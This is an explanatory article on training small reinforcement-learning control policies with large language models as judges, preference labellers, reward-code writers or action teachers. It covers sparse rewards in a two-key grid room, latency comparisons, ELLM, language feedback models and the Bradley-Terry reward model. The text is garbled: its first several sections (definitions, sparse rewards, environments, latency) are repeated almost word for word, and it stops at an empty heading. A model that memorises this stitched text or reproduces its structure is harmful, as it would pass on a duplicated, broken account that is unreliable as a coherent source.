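# Using large language models as sources of reward or action supervision for training small control policies

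## Small policies and where a language model can enter their training

In machine learning, a policy is the part of an agent, such as a robot or a game character, that chooses the next action based on what the agent currently observes. Most policies are neural networks, and those used for control are often tiny by current standards, with tens of thousands to tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can have a million times as many. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to help train small policies. The language model may score the agent's behaviour, compare two outcomes, write a reward function as a program, or propose the action to take. After training, the small policy runs without the language model.

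### Rewards, returns and a room with two keys

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a policy from experience. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

*Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task called ColoredDoorKey, set in a room laid out as a grid. The room might hold a red key, a blue key and a blue door that only the blue key opens. The state is the full situation: where the walls, keys and door are, where the agent stands, which way it faces and what it carries. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, perhaps only the squares in front of it. An action is one of a handful of moves, such as turning left, stepping forward or picking something up, and each action counts as one environment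 step.

The policy, written π, assigns a probability to every action given the observation. After each step *t* the environment pays a reward *r*ₜ, here +1 when the blue door opens and 0 otherwise. Because the task itself defines this number, it goes by the name of environment reward. The return adds up the rewards of an episode and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

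$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

*T* is the last step of the episode. The expectation averages over room layouts, chance events in the environment and the policy's random choices. Discounting gives faster solutions a higher return. With γ = 0.99, the value Zhou and colleagues used in their grid tasks, opening the door at step 36 yields a return of about 0.70, compared with about 0.37 at step 100.

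### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

A reward that is zero at almost every step is called sparse, and the +1 for the blue door is a clear case. The trouble is visible in the update rule. Policy-gradient methods, as Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, writes them out, change the network by a sum of terms of the form

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{R}_t$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The first factor is the direction that makes the chosen action likelier, and the second is some measure of the reward that came with it. As long as the agent has never opened the door, the second factor carries no information and the sum points nowhere useful. An untrained policy moves almost at random. It has to stumble to the blue key, pick it up, carry it across the room and use it on the door, all in one episode, before the environment tells it anything.

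Even then, credit assignment is a problem. The +1 arrives after dozens of actions, and the update strengthens the pointless ones along with the useful ones. If the agent happened to pick up the red key first and drop it again, the update makes that detour more likely too. These errors average out only over many successes.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained a network from scratch on ColoredDoorKey with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The network opened the door in 6.6% of test runs. Language models have improved since then, but that doesn't help PPO when it trains without one, and its scores are still low. In *Agentick*, Berseth (2026) ran PPO for 500,000 steps on each of 37 kinds of grid task, including one with coloured keys and doors. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a hand-built solver,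 PPO scored 0.074 with a reward only at the end of the episode and 0.226 with extra rewards for progress along the way. It scored 0.287 with these denser rewards and four times as many steps.

Denser rewards help, but someone has to supply them. A language model is a promising source because its training text includes many references to keys, doors and matching colours, while a policy that starts from random weights has none of this information.

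Experiments on the subject return again and again to a few simulated environments:

- MiniGrid is a family of small grid rooms with keys, doors and hazards, usually with sparse rewards.
- NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters, which generates a new dungeon for every game and hides most of it from the player.
- Meta-World is a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, controlled by continuous motor commands.
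- Habitat simulates the inside of homes, where a robot navigates and handles objects.
- Isaac Gym is Nvidia's physics simulator, which runs thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on one graphics processor.

### Why people train a small policy at all

A language model that already has the relevant knowledge could choose the actions itself, but its size is the first obstacle. For their MiniGrid tasks, Zhou and colleagues report a language model of 130 billion parameters and a student policy of 24 thousand, a ratio of more than five million. Their Habitat student, which had to process camera images, was larger at 10 million parameters, against 7 billion for the language model. Spigler points out that, apart from any need for compression, networks in reinforcement learning are small anyway because people want to shorten the long training.

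Delay is the harder constraint. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had the language model GLM-5.3 choose every action in CartPole, a classic exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The model kept the pole up for all 500 steps with no training on the task. The requests took 9.4 hours, more than a minute per action, for an episode that represents ten seconds of physical time. This worked only because the simulator paused while the model reasoned. The result comes from a single episode, but it suggests that by 2026 the obstacle in simple control is often speed and no longer competence.

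Smaller language models are faster than large ones but still much slower than small control policies. In the same work, SemIf-4B, a model designed for quick decisions, took about three days to get through the test episodes of 27 control tasks. PPO networks with two hidden layers of 64 units took 147 seconds on the same type of graphics card. They also scored 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.239 for SemIf-4B.

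*Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt, 2026) compares a small network with four language models on the shooter DOOM, with a decision required roughly every 114 milliseconds. The network, which has 1.3 million parameters, took 31 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, while the language models took between 0.6 and 13 seconds. The network also made 178 kills, against 13 for all the language models together, but I would not read much into that difference as a measure of skill.

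## Small policies and where a language model can enter their training

In machine learning, a policy is the part of an agent, such as a robot or a game character, that takes in current observations and chooses the next action. Most policies are neural networks, and those used for control are often small, with tens of thousands to tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can have a million times as many. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to help train small policies. The language model may score the agent's behaviour, compare two outcomes, write a reward function as a program, or propose the action to take. After training, the small policy runs without the language model.

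### Rewards, returns and a room with two keys

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a policy from experience. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

In one example task, an agent moves around a grid room that holds a red key, a blue key and a blue door, and only the key of the matching colour opens the door. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a task of this kind, called ColoredDoorKey, in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The state is the full situation: the positions of the walls, keys and door, the agent's position and direction, and what it carries. The observation is the part of the state the agent receives, perhaps only the squares in front of it. An action is one of a handful of moves, such as turning left, stepping forward or picking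 something up, and each action counts as one environment step.

The policy, written π, assigns a probability to every action given the observation. After each step *t* the environment pays a reward *r*ₜ, here +1 when the blue door opens and 0 otherwise. This is the environment reward, the one that the task itself defines. The return adds up the rewards of an episode and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

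$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

*T* is the last step of the episode. The expectation averages over room layouts, chance events in the environment and the policy's random choices. Discounting gives faster solutions a higher return. With γ = 0.99, the value Zhou and colleagues used in their grid tasks, opening the door at step 36 yields a return of about 0.70, compared with about 0.37 at step 100.

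### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

Researchers call a reward sparse when it is zero at almost every step, and the +1 for the blue door is a clear case. The trouble is visible in the update rule. Policy-gradient methods, as Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, writes them out, change the network by a sum of terms of the form

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{R}_t$$

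where θ stands for the network's parameters. The first factor is the direction that makes the chosen action likelier, and the second is some measure of the reward that came with it. As long as the agent has never opened the door, the second factor carries no information and the sum points nowhere useful. An untrained policy moves almost at random. It has to stumble on the blue key, pick it up, carry it across the room and use it on the door, all in one episode, before it receives any signal.

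Even then, credit assignment is a problem. The +1 reward arrives after dozens of actions, and the update reinforces the pointless ones along with the useful ones. If the agent picked up the red key and dropped it again along the way, the update reinforces that detour too. These errors average out only over many successes.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained a network from scratch on ColoredDoorKey with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The trained network opened the door in 6.6% of test runs. PPO also scored low in later work. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) ran it on 37 kinds of grid task, including one with coloured keys and doors, with 500,000 steps for each task and difficulty level. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a hand-programmed solver, PPO scored 0.074 with a reward only at the end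 of the episode and 0.226 with extra rewards for progress. With the denser rewards and four times as many steps, it scored 0.287.

Denser rewards help, but something has to supply them. A language model could do so because its training text contains many references to keys, doors and matching colours, while a randomly initialised policy contains no information about them.

Experiments on the subject keep returning to a few simulated environments:

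- MiniGrid is a family of small grid rooms with keys, doors and hazards, usually with sparse rewards.
- NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters, with a new dungeon for every game and most of it hidden from the player.
- Meta-World is a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm that takes continuous motor commands.
- Habitat simulates the inside of homes, where a robot navigates and handles objects.
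- Isaac Gym is Nvidia's physics simulator, which runs thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on one graphics processor.

### Why people train a small policy at all

Size is an obvious obstacle to using a language model directly as the policy, even if it already has the relevant knowledge. Zhou and colleagues report a policy of 24 thousand parameters for their MiniGrid tasks and a language model of 130 billion, a ratio of more than five million. Their Habitat policy, which had to process camera images, was larger at 10 million parameters, against 7 billion for the language model. Spigler points out that networks in reinforcement learning are small anyway, because people want to shorten the long training, so compression is not the only motive for a small policy.

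Delay is the harder constraint. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) let the language model GLM-5.3 choose every action in CartPole, an exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. With no training on the task, the model kept the pole up for all 500 steps, a perfect score. The requests took 9.4 hours, more than a minute per action, for an episode that represents ten seconds of physical time. This worked only because the simulator paused between actions. It was a single episode of an easy task, but it suggests that speed is now a bigger obstacle than competence in simple control.

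Smaller models do not necessarily solve this. In the same work, SemIf-4B, a model that returns an action at every step without learning the task first, took about three days to run the test episodes of 27 control tasks. PPO networks with two hidden layers of 64 units took 147 seconds on the same graphics card and scored 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.239 for SemIf-4B.

In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026) compared a small network with four language models on the shooting game DOOM, set up to require a decision roughly every 114 milliseconds. The network, with 1.3 million parameters, took 31 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, while the language models took between 0.6 and 13 seconds. The network also made 178 kills, against 13 for all the language models together, but this is weak evidence about skill. It had learned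 from about two hours of human play, whereas the language models had no practice, were given no objective in their prompt, and were not among the strongest of 2026.

Delay matters even more on robots. The humanoid controller in *Language-Forcing* (2026) issues 50 commands a second. Its policy computes them in batches, with a delay of 91 milliseconds per batch, and the deployed version leaves out the language model that served as a teacher. Large models can run on robots, but engineers have to work around a delay problem that small networks do not have. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) keeps the control rate fixed, computes actions in the background, and trains the policy to account for each action being based on an old observation.

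Large language models can also be expensive to run. In *AutoHarness* (2026), test runs of GPT-5.2 on 16 text games cost about $640, with only five to ten repetitions per game.

The actions can also be a poor fit for a model that produces words. The Habitat robot of Zhou and colleagues takes eleven numbers at each step, seven of them for the arm. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, found that GPT-4o did well at choosing actions directly only where the actions were coarse, such as clicking through web pages. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the mismatch between sentences and joint movements remains.

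A language model can also write the whole policy as a program, which replaces the small network. The best programs of Zheng and colleagues averaged 0.728 on the 27 tasks, compared with 0.656 for PPO. Most of the lead came from tasks with discrete actions, and on continuous control it was slight (0.633 against 0.603). The PPO runs used only one random seed and at most a million steps per task. A program is a serious alternative to a small network when the input is a few named quantities, but it is much less clear how to write the rules for raw camera images.

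### Four points of entry

A language model can enter the training of a small policy at four points, which differ in what they require of the model and how often it has to run.

| Entry point | What goes in | What comes out | When the language model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | One observation or episode, with a description of the task | A number or a yes/no verdict, used as reward | During training, for each item to score |
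| AI feedback | Two observations or clips, with a description of the goal | A preference, used to fit a reward model | Usually before training, to label a collection of pairs |
| Reward code | A description of the task and of the variables a program can read | A program that computes the reward | Before training, and between runs if it revises the program |
| Action supervision | A description of the current state and the available actions | An action, or probabilities over actions, for the policy to imitate | Usually during training, on states the policy visits |

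In the room with two keys, a language model giving direct scores might assign 0.6 to a moment when the agent holds the blue key. For AI feedback, it would compare that moment with one in which the agent holds the red key, and choose the blue-key moment. Many such choices then train a reward model, a separate network that maps observations to rewards. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links pairwise choices to scores. Reward code could be a few lines that add 0.2 when the variable for the carried object equals "blue key". Under action supervision, the language model acts as a teacher and answers "pick up the blue key", and a distillation loss penalises the student policy for the difference between its action probabilities and the teacher's.

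"Pick up the blue key" takes several moves on the grid. Teachers therefore often choose among options, which are skills such as "go to the key" that run for several steps and that someone must build beforehand. Scores, preferences and reward code do not require options. They specify what is worth reaching, but the policy must still find the movements by trial and error, so a language model can be useful even if it could never give the right joint angles.

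Calling the language model too often can make a method impractical. The experiment in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) used a MiniGrid room with one key and one door, and ran a 14-billion-parameter language model on an ordinary processor. Its reward term needed about two model calls per environment step, or about 60,000 calls for a short run of 30,000 steps. Training with this term would have taken weeks, so the experiment ran without it.

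Both halves of the table build on older methods. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues fitted reward models to human preferences, with people making the comparisons that a language model now makes. Spigler traces policy distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's actions, to Rusu and colleagues a little earlier. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes training a compact recurrent network on a language model's decisions to get an agent fast enough for live interaction with people.

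### The captioner

A language model that reads only text needs a captioner to turn observations, such as a simulator's grid of numbers or a camera image, into words. The captioner may be a simple program or another model. Zhou and colleagues wrote a parser for MiniGrid that fills a fixed template with every object in the agent's field of view and in its hands, producing sentences like "Agent sees a red key, a blue key, a blue door". In Habitat, they used a translator that lists the objects in the camera image.

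The language model cannot use any detail of the scene that the captioner leaves out. Without the colours, the sentence above would describe only two keys and a door, and even the best model would pick the right key only half the time. The template includes colours but not positions, so the model has enough information to choose a key but not to choose between turning left and turning right. This is tolerable with action supervision by options, since the option handles the navigation.

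The wording and layout of the input matter as well as its content. Berseth gave Qwen3.5-4B the same game states as character grids and as prose, and it scored 0.228 on the grids and 0.181 on the prose. In DOOM, GPT-4o-mini survived an average of 54 steps in preliminary runs with only a brightness picture made of characters, and 104 in the main test, where the input also included a grid of distances. Golchinfar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the distances. They also suspect that some detail is lost because language models split text into chunks of several characters, so a row of identical dots may merge into one chunk that hides the row's exact width.

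Reward code needs no captioner while the policy trains, but the variables it can read limit it much as captions limit a language model. If no variable records a key's colour, the reward cannot depend on that colour. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images or video together with text, so they do not need a verbal description of the scene, though they still depend on the camera angle and on what an image can show.

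The small policy keeps its own input, which is often richer than that of the language model teaching it. In the Habitat task of Zhou and colleagues, the policy received a 256-by-256-pixel depth image and 24 sensor readings, including the positions of the arm's joints. The teacher received a list of objects. It could infer from the list that the robot should now pick something up, but not how far the gripper was from the object.

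## Scores the model gives while the policy trains

Direct scores are the easiest way to use a language model in the training loop, because nobody has to write reward code or fit a reward model. However, every judgement requires a model call.

### One pass through the loop

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, described the loop at an early stage, with GPT-3 as the judge. In one of their tasks, a policy called Alice negotiates with a fixed partner, Bob, over how to split some books, hats and balls. Suppose a user wants Alice to be a versatile negotiator, who doesn't make the same proposal twice. Training then goes as follows:

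1. The user writes down the goal once, before training. This can be a description or a few examples, such as a negotiation in which Alice changes her offer, with the label "yes" and the reason that she made different proposals.
2. The policy plays an episode, here one complete negotiation.
3. A small program, *f*, turns the episode into text that lists the proposals and the final split.
4. The language model receives a prompt made of the task description, the user's goal, the text of the episode and a question, such as whether Alice is a versatile negotiator.
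5. A second program, *g*, searches the answer for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 or 0. If it finds neither, training skips the episode.
6. The learning algorithm takes this number as the reward and updates the policy, which then plays the next episode.

With ρ₁ for the task description, ρ₂ for the goal, ρ₄ for the question and τ for the episode, the reward is

$$r(\tau) = g\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\rho_1, \rho_2, f(\tau), \rho_4)\big)$$

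Any reinforcement learning algorithm will work, because only the source of the reward changes. If Alice offers one book and one hat, hears a counter-offer and then repeats her first proposal, the language model should answer "No" and the reward should be 0.

### GPT-3 as the judge

Kwon and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks. The first was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The policy played the responder for users with different preferences. Some would reject offers below 30% or 60% of the money, some would reject offers below $10 or $100, and some would reject anything but an even split. GPT-3 received either ten labelled examples or one example with a short explanation, but never the rule itself. The baseline was a small network trained to predict the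 labels from the same examples.

With ten examples, the network was about as accurate as GPT-3, but with one example, only GPT-3 stayed accurate. GPT-3's accuracy depended on the explanation, and fell by an average of 32% when Kwon and colleagues removed it.

The second task used matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each pick one of two actions and a table gives the payoffs. The prompt to GPT-3 named a familiar objective but gave no examples. The four objectives were the greatest total welfare, equal payoffs, Rawlsian fairness (the worst-off player should get as much as possible) and Pareto-optimality (nobody can gain without someone else losing). The baseline prompt left the objective out.

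In the negotiation task, GPT-3 received three example negotiations with explanations for each of four styles: versatile, push-over, competitive and stubborn. The table gives averages over the objectives in each task. Labelling accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the user's true objective, and policy accuracy is how often the trained policy satisfies that objective.

| Task | Labelling accuracy, GPT-3 | Labelling accuracy, baseline | Policy accuracy, GPT-3 reward | Policy accuracy, baseline reward | Policy accuracy, true reward |
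|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In the matrix games, the policies did better than their labels because a game can have several correct outcomes. GPT-3 counted as accurate only if it named no wrong outcomes, while the policy only had to reach one correct outcome. In the negotiations, the styles clearly differed, with competitive policies finishing an average of 2.9 points ahead of Bob and push-overs 3.0 points behind.

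*Reward Design with Language Models* also includes a pilot study with ten people, who chose a style such as "polite" or "ambitious" and labelled three example negotiations. They then rated two policies from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.72 to the policy trained for their style and 1.56 to one trained with the labels reversed. The result matters because nobody had a formula for "polite". The baseline network would have needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3's labels on the negotiation styles.

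These results are dated, since GPT-3 is many generations behind current models. The tasks were also easy to judge from text. A negotiation, for example, can be written out in full, unlike the motion of a robot arm. In two of the three tasks, an episode lasts a single step, and Kwon and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers in advance instead of calling it during training.

### Similarity in place of a verdict

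A language model can also provide a reward without generating any text. An encoder, a model that maps a sentence to a list of numbers called an embedding, processes both a caption of the current observation and a description of the goal. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(c, g) = \frac{E(c)\cdot E(g)}{\lVert E(c)\rVert\,\lVert E(g)\rVert}$$

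Here *c* is the caption, *g* the goal and *E* the encoder. The value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Encoders are smaller and faster than large language models, and they always give the same pair of sentences the same value.

ELLM, the method that Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) presented in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, combines this similarity with goals from a large model. At each step, the large model receives a caption of what the agent sees and carries, and suggests goals such as "chop tree". After the agent acts, a second captioner describes what it just did, and the encoder compares this caption with each suggestion. The reward is the highest similarity if it exceeds a threshold *T*, and zero otherwise:

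$$r_t = \begin{cases}\max_i \mathrm{sim}(c_t, g_t^i) & \text{if this exceeds } T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each goal pays only once per episode. Without this restriction, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They replaced its general-purpose "do" action with verb-noun pairs, which gave 260 actions, many of them nonsensical, such as drinking a furnace. Agents trained with ELLM and no environment reward unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and agents given a hand-coded reward for every sensible goal unlocked nine. The policies took a text embedding of the scene as well as the image, so running them required a captioner and a text encoder but not the large model.

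In Housekeep, a simulated home with misplaced objects, the large model answered yes or no for each pairing of an object and a place. Depending on the room, it rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. ELLM beat the novelty methods during pretraining in three of the four rooms, and its success rates were much higher in the two rooms where the model's answers were most accurate.

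Comparing embeddings also introduces errors. Du and colleagues replaced Crafter's exact captions with those of a trained captioner, which wrote more varied sentences. Chopping a tree then often earned the reward for chopping grass, because the sentences share words. Chopping grass never earned that reward, because the captions mentioned the sapling the agent collected, not the chopping. Training still worked, though less well. Missing suggestions cause a more lasting problem. The large model never proposed making a wooden pickaxe, so ELLM never rewarded it.

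In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), a language model breaks both the observation and the goal into objects with attributes, and the reward is the similarity between the two descriptions. In the room with two keys, the comparison would include the colour of the carried key as a separate item. If whole sentences were compared instead, "red" and "blue" would differ by only one word, and a general-purpose encoder may give the two versions nearly the same embedding.

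### A small model that learns the labels

Another way to reduce calls to the large model is to have it label a limited amount of behaviour, then train a smaller model to reproduce the labels. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) started with a policy trained on demonstrations. They let it act, gave GPT-4 text descriptions of 20 steps at a time, and asked it to list the steps that helped with the task. When the task was to put two candles in a drawer, GPT-4 listed putting a candle in the drawer but not closing a different drawer. They then trained a feedback model with 770 million parameters to predict whether GPT-4 would call an action productive, given the instruction, the recent observations and the action.

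After that, GPT-4 was no longer needed. The policy acted again, the feedback model labelled every step, and the policy learned to imitate those of its own actions labelled "productive". This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for "productive" and 0 otherwise, because the update increases the log-probability of the productive actions and leaves out the rest, just as a policy-gradient term vanishes when its reward is zero.

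On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the success rate rose from 62.6% to 64.1%, then to 74.6% after one more round in which the policy practised in the test environments with labels from the feedback model. Most of the improvement came from this practice, which required no GPT-4 calls. The same two stages raised the figure for ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, from 45.8% to 47.1% and then 49.3%, and for Touchdown, a navigation task on street photographs, from 57.5% to 59.7% and then 62.8%. The policies had 770 million parameters, far more than a typical small policy, so the experiment is better evidence for cheap labels than for what a small network can learn from them.

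The feedback model copied GPT-4 much better on ALFWorld, where its F1 score was 93.2, than on Touchdown, where it was 43.9. The F1 score penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100.

### Where direct scores break down

A yes/no verdict at the end of an episode is a sparse reward, so even if the judge is always right, an untrained policy has as little to learn from as it does with the +1 for the blue door. Giving partial credit requires a finer scale. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate unfinished ALFWorld episodes from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated at 0.61 with the true value of the situation, which they computed with a planner. This signal is useful, but many situations get the same rating because there are only five levels.

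Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in MiniGrid's DoorKey, where it must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. After each step, Llama 3.2 received the mission and a list of visible objects, and rated from 0 to 10 how much the new state helped. The agent's reward was the sum of the environment reward, the weighted rating and a bonus for surprising states. Two of the three runs learned, with average rewards of 0.3 to 0.5, and the third stayed below 0.2. With the surprise bonus alone, the three runs ended around 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.4, and near zero. Quadros and colleagues conclude that the combination works better, but three runs that vary this much do not show that the ratings helped. If they didn't, one reason may be that two states with the same visible objects get the same rating,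 even if the agent is walking away from the door in one of them.

Kwon and colleagues suggested using the model's probability for each answer instead of the answer itself, which would turn a yes/no judgment into a continuous score. *RRC* (2026) tests this idea in language model training, with a judge that reasons before it gives a label. The probabilities clustered near certainty, so responses of similar quality were still hard to tell apart. The setting is different from control, but a judge that reasons before answering is likely to give probabilities near certainty there too.

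Small differences matter most early in training, when nearly every episode fails and the reward has to distinguish the failures that came closer to success. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found that language models were 7 to 10 percentage points less accurate when they scored episodes separately than when they compared two. The gap was larger for the stronger model, so better models may not close it. Comparisons did not solve the problem of early failures, because the models' choices were close to chance when two failures were nearly equal.

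Wrong verdicts are especially harmful when success is rare. Let *p* be the share of episodes that succeed, α the chance of a "yes" for a failure, and β the chance of a "no" for a success. The average score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \alpha(1-p) + (1-\beta)p = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

Let α be the probability that the judge accepts a failed episode, and β the probability that it rejects a successful one. If α and β are constant and add up to less than 1, the average score still rises with the true success rate, so the best policy remains the best. But if 1% of episodes succeed, with α at 5% and β at 10%, about 85% of the positive rewards go to failures, and the policy needs many more episodes to average out the noise. In practice, α also varies with the policy's behaviour, so training can push the policy towards failures that the judge accepts.

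Two comparisons between models suggest how much labelling errors harm the policy. When Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2, labelling accuracy fell by 15 points and policy accuracy fell by 49. Zhong and colleagues checked by hand the steps that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had marked as productive. Depending on the benchmark, 78% to 100% of GPT-4's choices were right, compared with 32% to 48% of Llama 2's. Training with Llama 2's labels lowered the policy's success rate on ALFWorld from 62.6% to 56.0%.

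Irrelevant changes to a task can also change the model's answers. Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3 at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. Its lead over the baseline still shrank from 48 points to 36 when they shuffled which payoffs belonged to which actions in the matrix games. They suspect that GPT-3's training text included the standard versions of these games.

Changing the prompt can make the model's answers worse, but this doesn't always harm the trained agent. For the stubborn negotiator, labelling accuracy was 0.97 with the original prompt, 0.91 when synonyms such as "obstinate" replaced the keyword, and 0.79 with different explanations of the same examples. When Du and colleagues used a prompt with fewer examples in Crafter, the share of sensible suggestions dropped from 64.9% to 34.1%. The agents still learned about as well, partly because an impossible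 suggestion never produces a reward, whereas a false "yes" rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Calls for a run of one million steps

The number of calls depends on how often the model judges and how often the text repeats. One example is a run of one million environment steps in the room with two keys, where each episode lasts 100 steps and each call takes one second.

| When the model judges | Calls | Time, one call after another |
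|---|---|---|
| After every step | 1,000,000 | 11.6 days |
| Once per 20-step stretch | 50,000 | 13.9 hours |
| Once per episode | 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| After every step, with a cache and captions without positions | 16 | 16 seconds |

A cache stores each prompt with its answer, so the model only judges text it has not already judged. The 16 captions list only the visible objects and what the agent carries. With empty hands, the agent may or may not see each of the three objects, which gives 8 captions. Holding the red key gives another 4, since the blue key and the door may each be visible or not, and holding the blue key gives 4 more. Rooms with other colours would add captions, but the total would stay in the hundreds.

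This saving comes with a loss of information, because 16 captions can produce at most 16 different scores. Suppose the caption also gives positions in a room of 6 by 6 squares, with the door anywhere along the walls. The agent can stand on 36 squares and face 4 ways, the keys can lie on any two of the other 35 squares, and the door has 24 possible places. That makes more than four million captions before the agent has picked anything up. With a new layout in every episode, the cache would rarely help. A cache also repeats mistakes, because if the first answer for a caption is wrong, the policy gets the wrong reward every time that caption comes up.

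Du and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds per call to the language model. They estimated that without a cache, a run of five million steps would spend 27 hours on calls and cost thousands of dollars. They reused one cache across runs, and by the end of the project a new run needed almost no calls. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 stretches of 20 steps for GPT-4 to label, which caps the number of calls no matter how long the policy trains afterwards.

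Scoring once per episode requires few model calls, even without a cache, and lets the model consider the whole episode. But it brings back the credit assignment problem, because the policy gets only one score for 100 actions.

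## Preferences turned into a small reward model

AI feedback, which trains a small reward model on a language model's preferences, eases two problems with direct scores: the constant calls to the language model and the coarse scale. Once trained, the reward model runs quickly and is all the policy needs for its rewards.

### Why comparisons are easier

Suppose a language model has to rate, from 0 to 10, a moment when the agent in the room with two keys holds the blue key. The prompt doesn't define what a 6 means, so the model might answer 6, and in a separate call answer 7 for a moment when the agent holds the red key. If both moments appear in one prompt, the model only has to decide in which one the agent is closer to opening the blue door, and it can ignore everything the two descriptions have in common.

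*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that many coarse comparisons can also produce fine-grained rewards. A thousand observations, each compared with a few others, can end up with a thousand different rewards.

Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained policies both on ratings from 0 to 5 and on preferences. Ratings worked nearly as well as preferences on short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Policies trained on preference rewards scored an average of 89.9 across four domains, compared with 86.3 for those trained on rewards designed by people. This average slightly overstates the method's performance, because the model that judged the robot-arm tasks had extra training on captions of such scenes.

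A preference between two observations doesn't show whether either is good. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of observations, so a language model can't compare them all, and the reward model has to generalise from a sample.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Let *r*φ be the reward model, with φ for its parameters. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the annotator, here the language model, prefers observation *o*₁ to *o*₂ with probability

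$$P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\phi(o_1)-r_\phi(o_2))}}$$

If the blue-key observation has a reward of 2 and the red-key observation a reward of 0, the probability of preferring the blue key is 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives about 0.98.

Training adjusts φ so that the choices the language model actually made become likely. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

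$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) + (1-y)\log P_\phi(o_2 \succ o_1)\,\big]$$

The label *y* is 1 if the language model chose *o*₁, 0 if it chose *o*₂, and ½ if it had no preference. If the reward model gives the blue key a reward of 2 and the red key 0, the loss is 0.13 when the label favors blue and 2.13 when it favors red. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference is *P* − *y*, so the expected blue label widens the gap slightly (slope −0.12) and the surprising red label narrows it much more (slope 0.88).

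The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Rewards of 102 and 100 fit the labels as well as 2 and 0, but they would train a very different policy, because an agent that earns about 100 at every step gains most by making the episode last. The preferences don't determine the zero point, so it has to be set another way.

The size of the reward difference depends on how consistent the labels are. If the language model picks the blue key in 88% of comparisons, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2. If it picks the blue key every time, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and the final difference depends on the network and on when training stops. The formula allows only one reward per observation. If the language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, the best fit gives all three the same reward.

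### Motif, from game messages to a reward

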